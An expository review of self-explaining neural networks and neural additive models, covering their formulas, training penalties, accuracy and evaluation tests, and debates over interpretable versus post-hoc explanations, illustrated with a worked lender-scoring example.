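# Self-explaining neural networks and neural additive models: how they work, what they cannot show, and their use as baselines

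## Models built to show how they reach a prediction

Self-explaining neural networks and neural additive models are neural networks in which every prediction is a sum of terms that a person can inspect one at a time. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which computes a few quantities from the input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products. The weights change from one input to the next. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural additive model (NAM), which gives each input variable its own small network and adds up the outputs.

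An ordinary deep network mixes all its inputs in layer after layer, so no single part of it holds the effect of one input. Researchers call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is too complicated for any human to follow or that its owner keeps secret. SENNs and NAMs are designed to avoid the complexity, but their owners can still keep them secret.

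### Features, scores and link functions

Much of the work on these models concerns tabular data. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, compare such data to a spreadsheet in which each row is one observation, each column is one variable, and swapping any two columns loses no information. Each column is a feature, such as a hospital patient's age or blood pressure. The model turns the features in a row into a number called the score.

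If the target is a quantity such as a house price, the score can serve directly as the prediction. Yes-or-no outcomes need one more step, because a probability has to lie between 0 and 1 while a sum of terms can come out anywhere. Statisticians close the gap with a link function, a fixed function g that ties the expected outcome μ to the score η through g(μ) = η. The usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. To get from a score back to a probability one applies the inverse, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−η)). A score of 0 then corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a score of 1.3 to about 0.79. (Agarwal and colleagues give the logistic function itself as an example of a link. In the older statistical usage it is the inverse of one.)

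The terms add up on the scale of the score, so a term's effect on the probability depends on the score it is added to. Adding 0.6 to a score of 1.3 raises the probability by about 8 percentage points, but adding it to a score of 3.3 raises the probability by less than 2 points.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that they start from a black box that is already trained. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, recur throughout this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference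 between the model's average output and its output for one input and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could become known.

Either way, the explanation is separate from the model that made the prediction. In a model that is readable by construction, the terms a person reads are the same terms that produce the score. Researchers have not settled on vocabulary for this difference. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) follows Rudin in calling readable models "interpretable" and reserving "explainable" for black boxes with an explanation attached. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the two words interchangeably.

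How much of the model an explanation covers also matters. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can be right near one input and wrong elsewhere, since a feature that matters a great deal for one case may hardly matter overall. A NAM's curves, one per feature, together describe the whole model, so they hold for every input. A SENN computes new weights for each input, and those weights describe the model only near that input.

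The right form also does not guarantee that anyone can understand the result. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is visible. Agarwal and colleagues add that an additive model is interpretable only if its features are.

### Two ways to loosen a linear model

Both designs extend the linear model, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret this model: its features are observed or measured, each coefficient gives the direction and size of its feature's contribution, and the contributions are added together, so the effect of one feature is not mixed with that of another. But the model is rigid, because one more unit of a feature always changes the score by the same amount.

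One way to loosen the model is to let each straight line bend. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the linear sum with

g(μ) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ),

where each sⱼ is a smooth function of a single feature, shifted so that it averages zero. This is the generalized additive model (GAM), and later authors call its curves shape functions. Hastie and Tibshirani left the form of the curves open and estimated them from the data with a smoother. Their standard smoother goes along the values of a feature and, at each one, fits a short straight line to the nearest data points. A wide window gives a calm curve that may miss real bends, and a narrow one chases noise. They therefore chose the width largely by leaving out each point in turn and checking how well the rest predicted it. With several features, the procedure estimates one curve at a time and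 repeats.

Later models use the same formula but fit the curves differently. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build them from many small decision trees, which can reproduce sudden jumps that smooth curves flatten. NAMs fit them with neural networks.

The other way is to keep the straight lines and let their slopes change. In a varying-coefficient model the outcome is Y = a₁(U)X₁ + … + aₚ(U)Xₚ + ε, where ε is random error and each coefficient aⱼ is a function of another variable U, called the effect modifier. Fan and Zhang (1999) found the idea scattered through textbooks but credited Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with first exploring its potential. In *Application of the varying coefficient model*, a study of smoking in Italy, the effect modifier is time, so the coefficient that links a characteristic of a group to its smoking rate can change over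 the years.

In a SENN, a neural network computes the coefficients, written θ(x), from the whole input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network, so they add a training penalty that discourages the coefficients from changing quickly between similar inputs. The coefficients can also apply to learned concepts instead of raw features, such as the presence of a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit.

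### An example with two features

Suppose a lender scores a borrower's risk of default using the number of missed payments, a, and the debt in tens of thousands of dollars, d. Here are three possible models and the scores they give two borrowers. Both borrowers have missed two payments, but one owes $10,000 and the other $30,000.

| Model | Formula | Score at a = 2, d = 1 | Score at a = 2, d = 3 |
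|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5a + 0.3d | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Additive | a²/4 + 0.3d | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Self-explaining | (0.5d)·a + 0.3d | 1.3 | 3.9 |

For the first borrower, the models agree. For the second, the linear and additive models both add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the extra debt. They would add the same 0.6 for a borrower who had never missed a payment, because the effect of d doesn't depend on a in either formula. The additive model improves on the linear one by letting each missed payment add a different amount. The third raises its score by 9/4 − 4/4 = 1.25, while the second raises it by only 0.75. But these increases are also the same at every level of debt.

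In the self-explaining model, the weight on a is 0.5d, which rises from 0.5 for the first borrower to 1.5 for the second. The two missed payments therefore add 3.0 points to the score instead of 1.0. This increase of 2.0, plus 0.6 from the debt term, accounts for the whole rise of 2.6. With no missed payments, the same extra debt would have added only 0.6. When one feature's effect depends on the value of another, the two features interact, and a sum of one-feature curves cannot represent an interaction.

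A reader who sees only the second borrower's weights, 1.5 on missed payments and 0.3 on debt, cannot tell that the 1.5 came from the debt. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, describe a related method with the same limitation. It fits a separate linear rule for each case, using a large pretrained model for tables to pick out similar training cases. Over 386 evaluations, its accuracy came within 1.1 percentage points of the pretrained model's. They acknowledge that the contributions it reports leave out how the features influenced the choice of similar cases or the coefficients fitted to them.

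### The case for readable models, and the reply

Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. Her main argument is that any explanation simpler than the black box must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that matched it perfectly would equal the black box and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. That conclusion is rather hasty, since people rely on many instruments with known error rates. It is stronger when, as often happens, nobody can tell which cases the explanation gets wrong.

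Rudin would not accept even close agreement on outputs, because an explanation can reach the same outputs from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could put weight on race even if COMPAS never used it. She also notes that COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one in a hundred, over half of questionnaires will contain an error. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

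Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must predict less accurately, which is the usual objection to such models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Agarwal and colleagues' results are mixed. On credit-card fraud data, the NAM scored 0.980 and an unrestricted deep network 0.978, on a measure where 1 is perfect. On California house prices, the NAM's typical error was about 14 percent larger than the deep network's. Seet and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to be greatest where complicated interactions dominate. A gap on one dataset is consistent with Rudin's claim that there need not always be one, but it means that anyone choosing a model has to measure the gap on their own data.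 *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the existence of the trade-off contentious.

Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more work, because they need people who know the subject and because constraints such as sparsity (using few features or rules) lead to hard computational problems. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, models that optimise explicitly for sparsity took significantly longer to train, which supports her point about computation.

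Some authors reject the choice. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), critics dismiss post-hoc explanations as rationalisations, and pessimism about them now prevails in medicine and beyond. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies directly to Rudin that an explanation of a single prediction can bring out detail that a global account misses. Because such explanations can be wrong, it recommends testing them and limiting their use, much as the sciences manage the biases of human experts. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, concede part of Rudin's point in passing when they write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." They offer SHAP for models that are not simple.

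### Readable models as baselines

Researchers also use models with visible parts as baselines in four roles, even when they don't intend to deploy them.

These models are most commonly used as a baseline for accuracy. If a black box is barely more accurate than a GAM on the same data, its extra complexity adds little. Rudin proposes two policies based on this comparison. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

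Readable models can also serve as a baseline for judging explanations. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) add up the feature effects that an explanation reports and measure how well the total reproduces the black box's predictions on unseen data. They also test a GAM fitted directly, which indicates how well an additive description can reproduce those predictions and how close each explanation method comes to that level.

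Linear and additive models are also useful for testing explanation methods, because their formulas show how much each feature contributes. Explanations of a black box are hard to check because nobody knows the true contributions. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. If the lender's average borrower has a = 1 and d = 1, the linear model above gives the second borrower 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for missed payments and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for debt. Software meant to compute SHAP values is wrong if it returns anything else for this model.

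Additive models are also simple enough to prove theorems about. Selbæk and Hammer work with partial dependence curves, which plot a model's average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep the values they have in the data. They prove that when features are independent, adding up these curves gives the additive approximation to the model with the least squared error. For the self-explaining lender model, with the same averages, that approximation is 0.5a + 0.8d − 0.5. It gives the second borrower a score of 2.9, while the model gives 3.9, but no other additive formula would have a lower squared error across all borrowers. The theorem fails when features depend on one another. On Selbæk and Hammer's real datasets, 48 percent of the results from methods other than partial dependence exceeded what would have been the maximum if the features were independent.

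## The self-explaining neural network of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, both then at MIT, built the SENN out of three parts. The concept encoder, h(x), turns the input into k numbers, each of which should measure how strongly some recognisable thing is present. A second network, the parametrizer, takes the same input and produces a relevance weight for each of those numbers, θ₁(x) to θₖ(x). The aggregator multiplies each concept by its weight and combines the products into a score. In all their experiments it is a plain sum:

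f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

When there are several classes, each concept gets a separate weight for each class. A digit recogniser with five concepts and ten classes therefore computes fifty weights per image, although a reader mainly needs the five for the class the model chose. The explanation of a prediction is the list of pairs (hᵢ, θᵢ).

The parametrizer θ is meant to provide most of the model's power, so that the encoder h can stay simple. On tabular data, h passes on the raw features unchanged, and the explanation is a list of features with their weights for that one case. For small colour photographs, the encoder has two convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, and the parametrizer has five.

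NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published its three reviews. One reviewer, who wanted to reject the paper, objected that computing θ with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability". The reader sees the weights but not where they came from, as in the lender example. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, add that a SENN with learned concepts combines the outputs of two black boxes, whereas an ordinary network has one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defend the design by arguing that nobody needs to understand θ as a whole if the weights barely change around the case at hand, because the model then behaves like a linear one there.

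### The five conditions

Their formal definition allows aggregators other than a sum. A model of the form f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)) is self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

1. g is monotone and completely additively separable, which means that it adds up separate functions of the individual products, so no product changes the effect of another.
2. Raising any product θᵢhᵢ never lowers g.
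3. θ is locally difference bounded by h.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of the input.
5. k is small.

A sum, or a weighted sum with fixed positive weights, automatically meets the first two conditions. There is no test for the fourth and fifth. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave which concepts are suitable, and how many are too many, to be decided for each application, so whether a model belongs to the class is partly a matter of opinion.

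The third condition is the technical one. It holds if, for every input x₀, there are numbers δ > 0 and L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ.

The double bars stand for the size of a vector. Near x₀, the weights may change by at most L times as much as the concepts do. This resembles Lipschitz continuity, the standard way to limit how fast a function changes, except that the right-hand side measures the change in the concepts instead of the input. δ and L can differ between inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a version with a single L for all inputs, but they consider it too restrictive for real data, which often occupy thin and irregular regions of the input space.

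This requirement is weaker than it looks, because L can be any finite number, even a million. If the concepts are the raw features, any θ built from standard network layers satisfies it, even one trained without a stability penalty. The requirement is stricter when the concepts are learned. Two neighbouring inputs with identical concept values must then have identical weights, because the right-hand side is zero. The architecture does not ensure this, since the parametrizer receives the full input and its output can depend on details that the encoder dropped, so in practice the stability of the weights has to come from training.

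### The penalty and the loss

Suppose for a moment that the weights were constants. The score would then be linear in the concepts, and θᵢ would be the rate at which it changes with concept i. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the real model to behave like this around each input. Writing z for the concept values h(x) and treating the score as a function of z, the chain rule gives

∇ₓf = ∇_z f · Jₕ.

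Here ∇ₓf lists how fast the score changes with each input feature, ∇_z f lists how fast it changes with each concept, and Jₕ, the Jacobian, is the table of how fast each concept changes with each input feature. The goal is θ(x) ≈ ∇_z f. That is hard to enforce directly, so they put θ in the place of ∇_z f and penalise whatever difference remains:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖.

Standard training software can compute all of these terms. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about a later re-implementation, describes the penalty as comparing the derivative of the whole model with the derivative the model would have if the weights were held fixed.

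When the aggregator is a plain sum, the product rule gives the full derivative as θᵀJₕ + Σhᵢ∇θᵢ. The first term cancels in that difference, which leaves a penalty of ‖Σhᵢ∇θᵢ‖, the size of the changes in the weights multiplied by the values of their concepts. For the self-explaining lender model above, (0.5d)·a + 0.3d, the penalty is 0.5a, or 1.0 for a borrower with two missed payments. This borrower's explanation lists a weight of 0.3 on debt, but another $10,000 of debt would add 1.3 to the score, and the penalty is the difference between those two numbers.

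A low penalty still does not guarantee steady weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the penalty as a proxy for what they want, and it can fail when, for example, the score equals the larger of a and d. A SENN can express this score with a weight of 1 on a and 0 on d where a is larger, and the reverse where d is larger. On either side of the tie the weights equal the true rates of change, so the penalty is zero, yet two nearly identical borrowers on opposite sides get opposite explanations. A real network would switch steeply instead of instantly, with a positive penalty in a narrow band around the tie.

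The complete training objective has three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂).

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second is the penalty just derived, and λ sets how much accuracy training may give up for steadier weights. The third applies only to learned concepts and penalises the encoder for losing information about the input. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) trains its models with the same three terms.

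### Learning concepts and showing them to people

Ideally, experts would supply the concepts, such as the irregular or elongated tissue that doctors look for when they suspect a tumour. When no such list exists, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola learn the concepts together with the rest of the model and set three requirements. The concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input (fidelity), a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe any input (diversity), and people should immediately understand what each concept means (grounding).

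For fidelity, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train h as the encoder of an autoencoder, whose decoder tries to rebuild the input from the concept values alone. The loss includes the difference between the input x and the reconstruction x̂, which penalizes the encoder for discarding information the decoder needs. For diversity, they add a sparsity term that favours encodings with only a few active concepts for any given input.

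Neither device makes a concept understandable, so the third requirement depends on how the concepts are displayed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola represent each concept by its prototypes, the few examples in the data with the highest values of hᵢ. A viewer works out what these images have in common. The researchers also mention generating artificial inputs that activate only one concept, or inspecting the encoder's filters, but leave both for later work.

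Four graduate students, including Hussain, Hoenes and Bardarov, re-implemented the model from scratch and were unconvinced that these devices suffice. They point out in their blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, that sparsity limits how many concepts are active but does not keep them distinct, so a single concept could encode both the thickness and the roundness of a digit. They also consider it arbitrary to illustrate a concept with the examples that have its highest values, since those with the lowest would suggest a different meaning. The stability penalty does not protect the encoder, and Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* to change explanations without changing predictions.

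### Accuracy

All three NIPS reviewers wanted better evidence that a SENN predicts as well as an ordinary network. One wrote in a published review that the submission reported only an error rate of "below 3 percent" on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and called that uncompetitive. The appendix to the published paper reports the error rate more precisely.

On MNIST, the SENN classified 99.11 percent of test images correctly with no stability penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7 percent with the strongest one tried (λ = 1). On the 10,000 test images, that is an increase from 89 errors to 130. The accuracy without the penalty is slightly above what LeNet, a small convolutional network, typically achieves. The model that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for their illustrations reached 99.03 percent. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a paper by graduate students, reports matching accuracies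 on MNIST and COMPAS but a considerably faster fall in accuracy as the penalty increased.

On the COMPAS data, the SENN scored 82.02 percent and logistic regression 78.54 percent. According to the paper, the label is the risk score that the proprietary algorithm assigned, so the task is to imitate COMPAS rather than to predict who reoffends. The data contain people with identical features but different labels, which no model can get entirely right. Where at least 80 percent of the people with identical features shared a label, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed the rest, so the two figures are comparable with each other but not with results on the unfiltered data. Because logistic regression is linear, the SENN's 3.5-point lead is evidence that letting the weights vary helps, but it doesn't show whether the SENN performs as well as a black-box model.

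CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was the hardest test. The SENN reached 78.56 percent accuracy, which its designers describe as on par for regularised models of that size. For the tabular datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive, they report only that performance was "competitive". This evidence supports the modest claim that the SENN format reduces accuracy only slightly on small and mostly easy problems.

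### The faithfulness test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether the weights reflect each concept's effect on the prediction by removing one concept at a time and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. If the weights are faithful, removing a heavily weighted concept should lower the probability more than removing a lightly weighted one. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the weights and the drops. They computed it for SENN, LIME and SHAP on UCI data with raw features as concepts, and separately for SENN on MNIST with learned concepts.

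Removing a feature is awkward in most models. An image can't have a missing pixel, so researchers paint the pixel black or grey, which produces an image unlike anything in the model's training data. In a SENN, they can set θᵢ to zero instead. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola present this as an advantage, and it does avoid strange inputs, but it also makes the test partly circular. When the aggregator is a sum, setting θᵢ to zero lowers the score by exactly θᵢhᵢ. The test then measures how well θᵢ correlates with θᵢhᵢ (after conversion to a probability), which depends largely on the values of the concepts.

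Suppose a feature has a positive weight and a negative value. Negative values are common because the UCI features were rescaled to average zero. The product of the two lowers the score, so removing the feature raises the probability. This reduces the faithfulness score, even though the explanation describes the sum correctly. The student paper *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* therefore concludes that people should read the product θᵢhᵢ as the contribution instead of θᵢ alone.

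This kind of removal also leaves some of the feature's influence in place, because the parametrizer computed the other weights from an input that still contained the feature. For example, the lender's second borrower has two missed payments, $30,000 of debt and a score of 3.9. Setting the weight on debt to zero lowers the score by 0.9. If the borrower had no debt, the weight on missed payments would also be zero, and the score would fall by the full 3.9.

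### The stability test

The last test is for stability. Given an input xᵢ, one searches the inputs xⱼ within a small distance ε for the one that maximises

‖e(xᵢ) − e(xⱼ)‖ / ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖,

where e(x) is the explanation of x. The result, L̂, is an estimate of the worst case, and a lower value means greater stability. For a SENN, e(x) is θ(x). For methods that explain raw inputs, x takes the place of h(x) in the denominator. Features such as sex or type of offence cannot change by tiny amounts, so for data like COMPAS the search covers only pairs of real examples.

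Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that SENN "consistently and substantially" outperformed all the other methods, which were LIME, SHAP, occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records the effect) and several gradient-based methods, including saliency maps and integrated gradients. For a handwritten 7 on their poster summarising the work, the ratio was 6.23 for LIME, between 0.91 and 1.66 for the other post-hoc methods shown, and 0.01 for SENN.

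On the UCI tables, this comparison uses the same denominator for every method, because SENN's concepts there are the raw features. It is less fair on MNIST, where the test divides the change in SENN's explanation by the change in its own concepts, but divides the change in every other method's explanation by the change in the pixels. A model's concepts have no natural scale. Multiplying every concept by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves each product, each prediction and even the stability penalty the same. But it makes the numerator of the ratio a tenth of what it was and the denominator ten times larger, so SENN looks a hundred times more stable. The sparsity term discourages large concept values, but its strength in the experiments was only 0.00002. An additional test in the appendix, which uses random noise instead of a worst-case search, divides by the change in the pixels for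 every method. However, the numerator is still the change in weights on a few concepts for SENN and the change in scores for hundreds of pixels for the other methods.

The tables have a second mismatch because they compare SENN's weights with SHAP's contributions, which change with the input even when the model's weights are constant. For the linear lender model, 0.5a + 0.3d, the weights never change, so a SENN version would get a perfect ratio of 0. The SHAP value for missed payments rises by 0.5 with each additional one, so SHAP would get a ratio of 0.5 even though it explains the same model correctly. Measuring SENN by its products θᵢhᵢ would have made the two comparable.

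The models being explained were probably different too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), a companion paper on post-hoc methods alone, used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests on the UCI data. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps, and an accurate explanation may have to change abruptly too. If the SENN comparison used the same forests, some of the instability it measured came from the forests. LIME also relies on random samples, 100 per explanation in these experiments, so it can give somewhat different explanations for the same input.

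The comparison put SENN at a disadvantage because the search for its worst cases followed gradients. The search for the other methods' worst cases could not use gradients and made 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for the rest. A weaker search tends to miss the worst case, so the true figures for the other methods could be higher than reported.

Later work on the metric addresses some of these problems. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose measuring percentage changes, because explanation methods produce numbers of very different sizes. That would remove the effect of multiplying or dividing all the weights by 10, but percentage changes become very large when a weight is close to zero. They also object that the original ratio ignores whether the model's behaviour changed between the two inputs, and offer versions that divide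 by the change in the model's internal activations or in its output. They tested post-hoc methods on three datasets and found none completely stable.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that a test of an explanation method should expose weaknesses in the method, not in the network it explains. In one of their examples, adding noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, although they remained numerically close to the original. They therefore compare explanations only between inputs to which the network gives similar scores.

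Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this difficulty themselves in the companion paper, where they ask whether explanations should be stable when the model is not. They conclude that it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model needs to know about every influence, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon that the model predicts is better served by the influences that persist. The paper also includes examples in which the instability can hardly be blamed on the model. In one, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog moved a network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the saliency map dramatically.

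The stability results are a more convincing test of the penalty because they compare SENNs only with other SENNs. On the breast cancer and COMPAS data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as they raised λ, although accuracy often improved at first. They also show two people in the COMPAS data who differ only in whether the record lists them as African American. With the penalty, the weights for the two are more consistent. Because a SENN uses these weights to calculate its prediction, making them more alike changes how the model treats the two people, whereas smoothing a post-hoc explanation could hide a real difference in treatment.

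### Are the explanations understandable?

The remaining question is whether people understand the explanations, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call explicitness or intelligibility. They addressed it by looking at examples. One figure sets SENN's explanations for two digits beside the heat maps of other methods. A concept whose prototypes are mostly 7s, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpret as diagonal strokes, counts strongly in favour of both predictions. For the second digit, a concept characterised by stylised 2s also matters. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mostly capture colours and patterns such as stripes. The SENN classified one image of a deer as a ship, and the weights suggest that the blue background caused the error, which is useful information for a developer.

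These examples are suggestive, but the designers chose and interpreted them. The paper reports no user study. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe three levels of evidence for interpretability: formal measures that involve no people, simplified tasks with ordinary users, and real tasks with the system's intended expert users. The faithfulness and stability scores are on the first level. Their example of the second is an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online and measured how well explanations helped them choose the better of several text classifiers. A comparable study of SENN could have asked people to name a concept from its prototypes, or to guess from the weights how the model would classify a new digit.

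The informal evidence since then is discouraging. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the four students write that it was difficult to find an example whose explanation "makes sense", and that such examples were not representative. They read the 7-like concept as a horizontal dash with a diagonal stroke, and remark that this takes some imagination. *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–25 course project by Gandini and Genoni, compared SENN with LIME and integrated gradients on MNIST and on a version of MNIST with a misleading cue added. It concluded, mainly from inspecting examples, that SENN's explanations were not meaningful. Both student projects, like the original paper, relied largely on the judgement of the people who ran them, so they are not conclusive. The four students also caution that many factors affect such experiments and that their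 failure to get good explanations does not prove the original results invalid.

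## Whether input-dependent weights explain a prediction

When a SENN gives a poor explanation, the cause could be the learned concepts or the weights. If the concepts are the raw features, so that h(x) = x, only the weights could be the cause. The score is then θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ, or θ(x)·x.

This form can match any function f at every input except x = 0, where the sum is always 0. Setting θ(x) = f(x)x/‖x‖² gives θ(x)·x = f(x) at every other input, and adding an offset to the sum removes the exception. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe a model with unrestricted weights as "nearly as powerful as" any deep network.

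The function does not determine the weights either. Suppose f(x) = 2x₁² + 2x₂², so that x = (3, 4) gives 50. The recipe above produces the weights (6, 8), and the two features contribute 18 and 32. The weights (50/3, 0) also give 50, but the first feature then accounts for the whole score. With (−10, 20), the contributions are −30 and 80, so the first feature lowers the score. Adding any multiple of (4, −3) to the weights leaves the score unchanged, since 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. With n features there are n − 1 such independent directions, or 783 for an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels.

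Two networks could therefore make the same prediction for every input and give different explanations. Each explanation would correctly list the numbers that its network added up, but it would not show how the features affect the score. At (3, 4), the score of the example function rises at a rate of 12 per unit of x₁ and 16 per unit of x₂, and none of the three sets of weights contains those rates.

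Designers narrow the choice by constraining the weights, and Ji and colleagues sort this family of models by the constraint. Some models limit the sum of the absolute weights. Attention-based models require nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and others allow only zeros and a fixed number of ones. The constraint affects the explanation. In the example, (0, 12.5) has the smallest sum of absolute weights that still gives 50, so the user would be told that only the second feature mattered. If the designer limited the sum of squares instead, the smallest solution would be (6, 8), and the user would be told that both features mattered. Ji and colleagues warn that without suitable constraints, such weights can encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions between features.

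### What a perfect stability penalty would guarantee

SENN's own constraint is less arbitrary. It penalizes the gap between the weights and the score's true rates of change. With h(x) = x, the penalty is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, which is zero only if θ(x) = ∇f(x). At most one set of weights can therefore make the penalty zero for a given function, which would settle which explanation is right.

But not every function allows a zero penalty. Substituting θ = ∇f into f(x) = θ(x)·x gives

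f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.

If the equation above holds everywhere, multiplying all the features by a positive number t must multiply the score by t. With φ(t) = f(tx), the chain rule gives φ′(t) = ∇f(tx)·x, which equals φ(t)/t by that equation. The ratio φ(t)/t then has a derivative of zero, so it is constant, and f(tx) = t·f(x). Doubling every feature of the example function quadruples its score, and at (3, 4) ∇f(x)·x is 12 × 3 + 16 × 4 = 100, while f(x) is 50, so no choice of weights gives that function a penalty of zero everywhere.

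A function that scales in this way can still be very complicated. Many deep networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Their layers usually add constants, called biases. Without biases, such a network only multiplies its input by matrices and switches some units off. A small change to the input normally leaves the same units switched on, so near that input the whole network acts as one fixed matrix. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) states as a proposition that a ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. The exceptions are the boundaries where a unit switches on or off, which take up no volume.

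With θ = ∇f, then, a bias-free ReLU network of any depth has the form of a SENN and a penalty of zero almost everywhere, even if it has dozens of layers and is far from simple. Bias-free networks can also perform well. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that removing the biases from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only marginally reduced how often the right label was among the network's five best guesses. For networks with biases, *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) derives a similar formula, in which the score is ∇f(x)·x plus a remainder that stays constant until a unit switches on or off. A SENN could include that remainder if its offset could change with the input.

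But the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the boundaries, whereas the parametrizer of a SENN is normally a continuous function. If its weights were continuous everywhere and the penalty were exactly zero everywhere, the model would have to be linear, because f(tx) = t·f(x) makes the weights constant along every straight line out from zero, and all those lines meet at zero, so they must share the same weights. Training, however, applies the penalty only at the training examples, so the weights can change steeply in between. A low penalty is therefore good evidence that the weights are the right slopes at the examples where it was measured, but weak evidence that the model is simple.

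How much the SENN form adds in this case is also debatable. With a zero penalty, the contributions θᵢxᵢ equal the gradient multiplied by the input, which is an existing post-hoc explanation and one of the methods Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared with SENN. Lobet and Chiaromonte would treat the two differently. They require a model to compute its weights before the prediction and then use them in a simple final step, a condition they call immediate precedence. Gradients fail it because they are by-products of the computation. But the function and all the numbers in the explanation can be the same in both cases, so a user could not tell from the explanation which kind of model produced it.

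### Pixel weights on images with a known answer

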